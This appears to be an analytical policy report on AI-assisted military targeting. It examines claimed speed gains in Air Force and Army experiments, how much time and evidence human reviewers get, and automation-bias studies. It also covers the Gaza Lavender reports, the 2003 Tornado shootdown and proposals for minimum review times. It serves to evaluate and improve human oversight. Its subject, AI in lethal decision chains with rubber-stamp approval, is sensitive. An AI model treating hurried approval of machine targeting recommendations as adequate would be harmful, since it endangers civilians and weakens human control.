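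The accuracy figures compare the best tool with people in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew. Picking the best of several tools once the results are in also favours the software, because a tool may come first partly by luck, especially if the evaluators scored only a few of its plans. The release does not give the number scored, so 97% could mean 32 plans out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. It also leaves out who judged the plans, what criteria they used, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

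More than half of the professionals' options failed. Ohlund explained why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike, but others involved investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual weapons data, because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months.

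It makes sense to test people this way because CJADC2 is supposed to let officers combine weapons from every service, so they will face unfamiliar options in a real war too. The software had no experience of the scenarios either, and both sides received the same briefing material of about 20 pages. But the 48% is people's result on a deliberately hard test, and an experienced crew planning an ordinary airstrike might do much better.

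The company with the 97% tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The "under one minute" does not appear to include this work. In a war, the data would keep changing, so someone would have to repeat at least some of the preparation.

Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered details from the briefing, while the computer did not. Some of the gain may therefore have come from well-organised data. The Air Force could measure how much by giving one crew the AI tool and another the same cleaned-up data in an ordinary searchable display. If the share of viable plans from the crew with the ordinary display rose from 48% to 80%, for example, most of the improvement in quality would be available without AI.

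DASH 3 was also a weak test of the kind of error that General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced its effects to operators, such as an airfield closing. A tool could score 97% without showing that it could work out which sensors see through cloud. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the experiment, told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, but Ohlund said in the official release that it was not a primary focus.

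The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that were invented or unrelated to the problem. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. She meant that those plans were mostly finished, not that 80% of plans were valid. It is unclear whether the evaluators scored the tools' plans before or after operators completed them. Ohlund himself said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Breaking Defense adds that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

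### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, the Air Force connected the three decisions for the first time in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers.

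Connecting the tools makes the test more realistic because errors can pass from one to the next. If each of three tools gave valid answers 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three answers would be valid in 73% of cases. A person checking the output between steps could catch some errors, but checking would take time. An accuracy rate for the whole sequence would therefore be more useful than separate rates for each tool.

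The Air Force's main evidence on speed is an account from Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six with the tool. At five or six per 50 to 60 minutes, each tasking would take about 8 to 12 minutes. This is one participant's estimate, and his team had also had a week to practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was "ongoing" but early trends showed a significant acceleration, as in previous experiments (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

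In another DASH experiment that followed in July, military and industry teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley adds in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. This is a useful test because a plan that was lawful and approved at the start may no longer be allowed a few minutes later, and a fast tool still using the old rules would quickly produce invalid plans.

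The July experiment was also measured better. Laboratory software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools and showed operators and developers the results of each trial immediately. The Air Force therefore has figures for individual trials. The press release claims that the experiment significantly accelerated the kill chain but gives no times or error rates. Publishing the trial figures, with the number of runs and the scoring rules, would let outsiders check that claim and see whether the slow cases improved as much as the average.

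### Why these are planning times

DASH measured how long people or software spent on particular planning decisions. In DASH 2, for example, somebody had already identified the target when the battle manager received the task, so the measurement excluded the time for a sensor's data to arrive and for an analyst or detection model to find the object. The software's eight seconds also excluded any approval by a commander.

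The approval can involve someone outside the room. Ohlund noted in the MASH release that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon and instead prepares the options for a general. A tool may produce the options in under a minute, but approval could take longer if the general is asleep, in a meeting or working through other decisions.

Suppose a case takes 60 minutes from observation to approval, and staff spend 19 of them drafting courses of action. If software cuts the drafting to one minute, the total falls to 42 minutes. Drafting is 19 times faster, but the whole process is only 1.4 times faster. The gain would be larger in a headquarters where drafting took up most of the time, so the tool's value could vary widely between headquarters.

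Measuring the full interval would be easier in a simulation than in a war, because the simulator can record exactly when each object came within a sensor's view and what the object really was. If the organisers also recorded when an officer with the right authority approved a plan, they could report sensor-to-decision time and accuracy for the same cases.

### Project Convergence and claims about volume

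After the first Project Convergence exercise, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2020, US Army leaders said that sensor-to-shooter time had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. This measure covers a longer part of the kill chain than the DASH figures do. It is closer to sensor-to-decision time because it starts with the sensor, but it also includes sending the order to a weapon.

The 20-second figure is evidence that the Army could pass data from a sensor to a weapon very quickly in the exercise, but it doesn't show how often the Army could do so in combat. Organisers of an exercise can choose the sensors and weapons, connect them in advance and have crews waiting for a target, so the result may leave out much of the delay that a headquarters would normally face. The claim also includes no error rate, and it is six years old, so it doesn't measure current AI.

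The Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of Pentagon exercises, have tested AI and data sharing across several commands. Other claims concern the number of targets. Central Command has been linked to a tenfold rise in targets. XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that was an early user of Maven, has been linked to a rate of 55 targets a day, which officials hoped to raise to 5,000. The 5,000 figure is a goal, not a test result, and is about 91 times the earlier rate.

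These volumes, like the count of strikes in Iran, do not measure how long any one decision took. They also depend on what counts as a target, because software could raise detections tenfold while approvals barely changed.

### What independent assessments have measured

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data and AI applications. In July 2026, at the end of Project Convergence Capstone 6 in California, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) claims that unified data will "vastly increase the speed" of commanders' decisions. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that two divisions had been testing prototypes for almost a year, and that officials said some parts might not go any further.

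In August, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reported findings on the project's schedule and cost. The auditors reviewed test results and interviewed officials but did not report a decision time, so the audit neither confirms nor contradicts the Army's claim about speed. The Army wants to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule of which units would receive the system each year nor an estimate of the total cost. The Pentagon agreed to produce both.

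GAO summarises an evaluation by the Army's own test command of an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators reported progress in AI applications and in sharing data with partners. They found the communications links "resilient and effective", although the exercise had not stressed them to their full capacity. Later tests were to examine how the software and its data work with poor or interrupted connections. Such conditions can lengthen decision time, since jamming can add minutes to transmission.

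The two prototypes would be hard to compare even with good timestamps. The 4th Infantry Division is testing software from the defence company Anduril with the full set of new NGC2 hardware, while the 25th Infantry Division has Lockheed Martin's software on hardware from an earlier upgrade. If one division reached decisions faster, the reason could be the software, the hardware, the staff or the type of unit.

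The Pentagon's operational test office would be another source of independent evidence, but a short search found no published decision times from it for NGC2, Maven or the DASH tools. The search also found none from the Global Information Dominance Experiments.

The Army can still collect better evidence because most of its divisions do not yet have NGC2. Evaluators could time decisions in several headquarters on the same set of exercises, give NGC2 to some of those headquarters, and then repeat the measurements in all of them. The results from units still waiting for the system would show how much people improve through practice alone. Evaluators would need to know early which units will get NGC2 first, and they could learn this from the schedule that GAO asked for.

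## Does a faster loop leave time for real human review?

A faster loop can leave more time for review, because software that finds a target sooner gives people longer to examine it before it disappears. In the launcher example, the centre could have given the reviewer all 880 seconds that AI saved in processing and still decided no later than before. Instead, with the short-review system, the centre cut the review from three minutes to one.

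Time available is how long the reviewer can take before the decision comes too late or other items pile up. Time spent is the review time in the log. Review quality is how well the reviewer tells sound recommendations from unsound ones. Suppose the order had to go out by 10:09 to catch the launcher. The reviewer opened the item at 10:04 and approved it at 10:05, so they had five minutes and spent one. The video was open for 25 seconds of that minute. We still don't know whether the reviewer would have noticed if the truck had been a fuel tanker.

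### What a reviewer needs besides time

The quality of human review was a central subject of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September 2026. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, according to Military Times. She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

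A reviewer needs evidence that could show the recommendation to be wrong. If the screen shows only "launcher 81%" and a cropped image the model selected, ten more minutes of review may add little. The commission opened the hearing with a 2004 case from Kirkuk, Iraq. Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A remote reviewer whose sensor detected only the car and the gunfire would have had much less reason to hesitate.

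Training affects how the reviewer uses the evidence. Someone who knows that the detection model performs poorly in snow will examine a snowy image more carefully. Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist, told the commission that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce very different outputs. He called for special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

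The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. If approving a strike takes one click but refusing it requires a written explanation and a call to a superior, a tired reviewer with a vague doubt has a reason to approve. An order to reach a certain number of targets by morning creates similar pressure, even if the rules allow every reviewer to refuse.

Finally, the workload has to be manageable. Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems at once could recognise a bad recommendation and step in before it caused harm.

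### How many targets can one reviewer handle?

The average time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers and the number of targets:

seconds per target = 86,400 × review posts ÷ targets per day

A day has 86,400 seconds, and a review post here means one position staffed around the clock. The table applies the formula to XVIII Airborne Corps' reported rate of 55 targets a day, its goal of 5,000, and the roughly 340 strikes a day in Iran.

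| Targets per day | One review post | Ten review posts |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 26 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 340 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 173 seconds |

The corps' figures are for targets "processed", which does not necessarily mean approved for attack. Many of the 5,000 might be detections that staff file, pass to another unit or discard. The table therefore shows how much time reviewers would have if each target needed a human decision, not how long anyone at the corps spends.

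The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers have no breaks or other duties and that targets arrive evenly. In practice, a commander who wants each target to get 173 seconds needs more than ten posts.

To keep 26 minutes per target while going from 55 targets a day to 5,000, the corps would need 91 posts. But AI is supposed to reduce staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats an earlier finding that 20 people using Maven at the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 12-hour shifts, 20 people can fill ten posts around the clock, so at 5,000 targets a day they would have less than three minutes for each, even if they did nothing but review.

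### Why approval rates mislead

The share of recommendations that reviewers approve is easy to calculate from a busy centre's log. People may read a 100% approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping and a 95% rate as a sign that someone is checking.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 50. Another has stopped looking and rejects 50 at random to appear attentive. Since 5% of the recommendations are wrong, a random 50 will contain two or three wrong ones on average, so 47 or 48 wrong recommendations get through. A third reviewer approves everything, including all 50 wrong recommendations.

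| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations approved | Sound recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Random | 95% | 47 or 48 | 47 or 48 | 90.5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The careful and random reviewers have the same approval rate, although the careful one stops every bad strike and the random one stops almost none. The share of correct decisions is also a poor measure. Because errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything scores 95%, while one who catches 40 of the 50 errors but also rejects 60 sound recommendations scores only 93%.

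A change in the approval rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. If it rises from 90% to 97% after a software update, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have begun to trust it too much.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To measure review quality, an evaluator has to know which recommendations are wrong. In an exercise, the evaluator can plant errors, mixing recommendations known to be wrong with others known to be sound, and see which ones the reviewers reject. Two rates summarise the result:

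hit rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

false-alarm rate = sound recommendations rejected ÷ all sound recommendations

The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The random reviewer's rates are both 5%, and a reviewer whose two rates are equal cannot tell good recommendations from bad.

The evaluator needs both rates because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a person's ability to discriminate from their strictness. The usual measure of that ability is

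d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.1. So does one with rates of 60% and 3%. They are equally good at spotting errors, but the first is stricter. A commander who tells staff to be more careful may only make them stricter, whereas better images or more time could raise d′ itself.

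The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that matter in practice, such as a fuel truck labelled as a launcher, correct coordinates attached to the wrong building, or an old database entry for a site that has since changed use. After Minab, the outdated entry is an obvious choice. Catch rates should be reported separately for each type of error, because reviewers might catch nearly all the mislabelled trucks and none of the outdated entries, and an average would hide the difference.

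The test also needs enough planted errors to measure the hit rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 160 out of 200, it narrows to about 74% to 85%. Planting errors very often would produce a large sample quickly but would also make reviewers suspicious. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. A test in which a third of the recommendations are wrong may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors when they normally see one in a hundred. Spreading the planted errors thinly over many shifts is safer, and any test on a live system needs a reliable way to stop an approved fake from becoming an order.

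The audit trail adds evidence about how reviewers reached their answers. If most reviewers who missed an outdated record never opened it, putting its date on the approval screen may fix the problem. If they opened it and still approved, they may need training.

An evaluator should also report the results by workload and by time of shift. Suppose reviewers catch 82% of planted errors in quiet hours and wrongly reject 6% of sound recommendations. In busy hours, they catch 44% and wrongly reject 5%. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the overall approval rate rises only from 90% to 93% in busy hours, but reviewers approve 56% of the wrong recommendations, up from 18%. Busy hours may also bring harder cases, so the evaluator should assign the same cases at random to quiet and busy sessions. The same method can compare the first hour of a shift with the twelfth.

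Mysyshyn asked for some of this at the September hearing, saying tests should include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt a system. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the Pentagon to collect data from real operations and determine afterwards whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Such reviews would cover real errors instead of invented ones. But they would mostly examine strikes that took place, so they would seldom show which recommendations human reviewers had rejected, rightly or wrongly.

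Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in an incident, which the law does not specifically require. Feldstein warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help people verify intelligence and notice changes in imagery. Reviewers using a tool that helps in these ways should catch a larger share of the errors planted in a test.

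### What experiments have found

Some experiments on automation bias work much like planted-error tests, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten attempts, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The person could then change their answer.

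The main measure was how often people switched. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

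But some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching is not always an error. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so the pattern it found for familiarity may no longer hold.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. This time they measured how often people switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI, using only the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

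The AI's wrong advice misled cadets in 3.9% of the AI rounds counted and civilians in 9.0%. These rates understate the problem, because the AI's advice was correct in many of those rounds and could not mislead anyone. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for practice results, attitudes to AI and other differences. The two intervals do not overlap.

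Military education may explain some of the gap, but the study cannot show how much. The cadets answered three years later than the civilians, all attended one American institution, and knew more about AI. They were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, so their answers may differ from those of officers at the end of a night shift.

The paper's finding on "algorithm aversion", meaning the rejection of correct advice from the AI, needs more caution. The paper reports it in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the civilians'. Cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so cadets probably received advice in roughly 520 of the easier rounds. The paper counts 516 cases of aversion, almost as many as the rounds with advice. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right, the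 AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, since testing is normally a reason for trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In a real operations centre, reviewers could trust a model because of a certificate from an old test, even in conditions that the test never covered.

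Neither aircraft study isolates the effect of time, because the harder rounds could differ in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. A medical experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI, with a time limit on half of the images in each session.

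AI improved the experts' results overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a judgment that the expert had got right alone. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent, and the experts relied more on the AI under it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues note that other studies disagree on whether time pressure increases or decreases reliance on automation.

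Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Military reviewers are also trained and have strong reasons to be accurate, so results from online workers may exaggerate the errors military reviewers would make. But few experts in these studies had to keep checking for 12 hours.

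These results justify testing military reviewers but can't establish a minimum review time. That would require an experiment that gives trained staff the same targeting cases for, say, 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds and finds where the hit rate stops rising.

### The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. The publications also shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The report relied on six intelligence officers, according to a Utrecht University summary, and put the number of people marked at up to 37,000.

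According to TRT World, one officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target", and that he handled dozens a day and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), the 20 seconds were for checking that the target was male, and early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choices.

The Israeli military disputes this picture, saying in a response quoted in The Conversation that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the Israeli systems. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators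 had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the officer described what he did and the military's statement describes what analysts must do. The 20-second figure comes from one person's account and is not a measured average. Timestamps for when officers opened and approved each item would show how common such short reviews were.

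If his account is right, the number of approvals alone does not explain the haste, because 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes a day. He may have had many other duties, but the report's explanation is that the army did not require a fuller check. Giving such an officer more time would change little unless the army also told him to use it. The check was also very narrow, since confirming that a target is male does not establish that he is a combatant.

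### The British Tornado shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's operators were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and received none.

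The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Their training had emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

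The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through another battery. They had not received one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The inquiry also blamed the rules of engagement, the planning of flight routes and the computer's very broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile.

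The American investigation concluded more narrowly that the battery had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had done nothing else, because new radar data would have corrected the computer's mistake. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited. A link to headquarters might have let the crew spot the error within the minute they had.

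People can also reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training people simply to distrust software would make such errors more likely.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

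In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. ARI accepts that speed has military value. Software can process more data than any staff, help a commander act before an opponent does, and keep a weapon working when jamming cuts its link to its operator. But ARI argues that people are least able to catch errors in these same conditions.

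ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives the reasoning for the five-second figure, which lies between two limits. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and further time adds little. The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse.

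Neither body of research measured the review task itself. A driver has to notice what is on the road, while a reviewer may have to compare a video with a database entry and a radio intercept, which takes longer. The combat research concerned old position data. A soldier may misidentify a vehicle if the screen shows where it was ten seconds ago, but this does not mean that ten seconds of thought are harmful when the data stay current. The evidence for a minimum of more than three seconds is stronger than the evidence for five seconds specifically.

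ARI also uses the Tornado case, saying that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and impact. This contradicts the British inquiry's figure of about one minute for the decision. By that figure, the crew had about 12 times the proposed five-second minimum and still shot down a friendly aircraft. ARI acknowledges that the case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the shooting.

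The proposal exempts systems that stop incoming munitions from the minimum review time. Tank defences such as Israel's Trophy have to destroy a rocket within milliseconds, and systems that intercept mortar shells have only seconds. Operational commanders could waive the minimum in other cases, and armed forces could require longer reviews where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

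One objection to a minimum review time is that the reviewer may not use it to review. A countdown can disable the approve button for five seconds while the reviewer looks at something else. In ARI's opening scenario, a naval officer can read a 94% confidence score but has no time to ask whether an intercepted signal came from the boat in the image. She could hardly find that out in five seconds either. In ARI's account, the minimum makes judgment possible, but judgment also depends on interface design, training and experience.

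A five-second minimum would also permit very high volumes. Reviewers at one post staffed around the clock could approve 17,280 targets a day. The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza would comply, as would a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which allows about 17 seconds for each. If a reviewer opened 20 recommendations together under one five-second countdown, each would get an average of a quarter of a second. A law would have to define the window separately for each target and state what the reviewer must be able to see during it.

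The opposite objection is that delay can get soldiers killed. Suppose a drone spots a gunman about to fire on a patrol. The target is a person, so the exclusion for incoming munitions does not apply. Nobody can request a waiver in five seconds, so the commander would have to grant it before the patrol set out. The minimum will seldom apply in combat if commanders grant such waivers routinely, but soldiers may die during the delay if they refuse. ARI concedes that opponents such as China or Russia could gain an advantage by fielding systems without a delay. It replies that US forces already work with delays in their data, and that fast air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot still leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

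ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the Senate and House armed services committees in June, sets a broader test, that a human operator should approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This covers more of what a reviewer needs than a countdown does, but it is harder to enforce because "genuine judgment" can't be timed. The Pentagon could check for it by planting errors in the material reviewers see. It could set the hit rate and false-alarm rate that reviewers must achieve at a system's expected workload, and lengthen the reviews or add staff until they reach them.

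## How does the AI system influence the choice before it is recorded?

A reviewer with enough time, clear images and the authority to refuse can still choose badly if the system never shows the best option. Planted errors test whether reviewers reject bad recommendations, but not whether a better one was missing. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* points out that AI can change the set of possible decisions as well as supply information about them. In the launcher example, the software changes that set several times before the reviewer opens the item.

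### What reaches the screen

A detection model scores each object, and the software typically shows only those above a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the software draws a yellow box around a launcher that scores 81% but not around one that scores 79%. Whoever set the threshold has in effect decided, before the shift began, that the software would not flag the second launcher to the operator.

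The same applies to systems that score people. Israel's Lavender system reportedly gave individuals in Gaza threat scores from 1 to 100, according to *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*. If a commander sets a threshold score, officers review only the names above it. The article describes a claim of about 90% accuracy as unvalidated. Even if 90% of the names above the threshold were correctly identified as militants, that figure would not show how many militants scored below it.

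Marking some objects can also make people less likely to find the rest. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) discusses "satisfaction of search", in which people stop looking once they have found a target. An analyst may also assume that the software has marked everything worth marking.

Decision support software can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"*. An option can drop out at any step. The software may never generate it, a filter may remove it, or it may rank too low to fit on the screen. Ranking also affects the choice among the remaining options, because a busy reviewer may study the first and skim the others.

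A confidence score of 81% is reliable only if about 81 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. A green label reading "high confidence" hides the difference between 81% and 99%. People also often choose differently when a description stresses losses instead of gains, even if the information is the same, as with "a 90% chance that no civilians are hurt" and "a 10% chance that civilians are hurt." Wood and colleagues warn that such framing effects may undermine careful judgment. Language models add a further risk because they can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, according to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025).

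Defaults can favour one option, for example if the strike is already selected when the item opens. The order of the evidence can have a similar effect, because a reviewer who sees the launcher video first may decide before seeing the 14% chance of a fuel truck. Options can also arrive one at a time. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) suggests showing results as the computer finds them when a full analysis would take too long. A commander in a hurry might then approve an early option before a better one appears.

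### An option that nobody saw

Suppose the launcher has parked in a yard beside some houses, and intelligence shows that it cannot fire for another hour. The software generates 40 ways to deal with it. Because the centre wants quick results, someone has set a filter to remove any option that takes more than ten minutes. The filter removes the best option, which is to keep the drone overhead for 15 minutes until the launcher reaches an empty road, and strike it there.

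The screen shows three options for striking the yard, with four, two and one expected civilian deaths. The reviewer spends 160 seconds on the options, opens the video and the site record, and chooses the third.

The sensor-to-decision time is 300 seconds, and the log shows a careful review. This would not count as a failure in a planted-error test, because the descriptions of all three strikes are accurate. Yet the reviewer accepted an expected civilian death that waiting would probably have avoided. The filter did not make the decision faster, since the reviewer could have approved the later strike within the same 300 seconds.

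If the log contains the software's full output, an investigator might find the missing option among the 37 that did not appear. But if the software plans only for the truck's current position, it never generated that option, so the log does not contain it.

### Model influence and the weight of advice

Model influence is the difference between what a person chooses with an AI system and what they would have chosen without it. In the yard case, it depends on whether the reviewer would have thought of waiting on their own. Evaluators have to estimate this influence because the same person can't make the same decision for the first time both with and without the system.

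One way to measure the software's influence is to compare reviewers who use it with similar reviewers who don't. If 30 of 100 reviewers choose to strike without the software and 55 of 100 do so with it, the average influence is 25 percentage points. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If the software leads 20 reviewers to strike who would otherwise have held fire, and 20 others to hold fire who would otherwise have struck, it changes 40 decisions but the number of strikes stays the same.

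Another way is to ask for a judgment before and after the advice. When the judgment is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that the truck is a launcher. The software's estimate is 80%, and the reviewer settles on 70%. The weight is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the reviewer moved three-quarters of the way to the software's estimate. A weight of 0 means the reviewer did not move, 1 means they adopted the software's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

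The formula is undefined when the first judgment already matches the advice, because it then divides by zero. The advice may still have made the reviewer more confident. Small gaps between the first judgment and the advice also produce odd results. A reviewer who starts at 78%, hears 80% and ends at 82% has a weight of 2 after moving only four points.

A weight of 0.75 can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is correct. If the truck is a launcher, moving from 40% to 70% brought the reviewer closer to the truth, but if it is a fuel truck, the advice made the judgment worse. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* therefore examines whether people's reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation. A reviewer who gives correct advice a weight of 0.75 and wrong advice a weight of 0.1 is using the system well, while one who gives both 0.75 is following it without telling good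 advice from bad.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure the effect of options the software omits. An estimate of how likely a truck is to be a launcher doesn't reflect the software's earlier choice of which truck to show. In the yard case, a reviewer could ignore the software's ranking completely and still pick from a list that lacked the best option.

### Four ways to test for influence

The simplest design is to record the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's advice. At 180 items an hour, an extra 30 seconds per item would require one and a half more reviewers, although a centre could use the design on a random sample instead. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence suggesting that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they decide for themselves first. The measured influence may therefore be lower than in normal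 use, though the reduced reliance on wrong advice may be a good reason to adopt the procedure.

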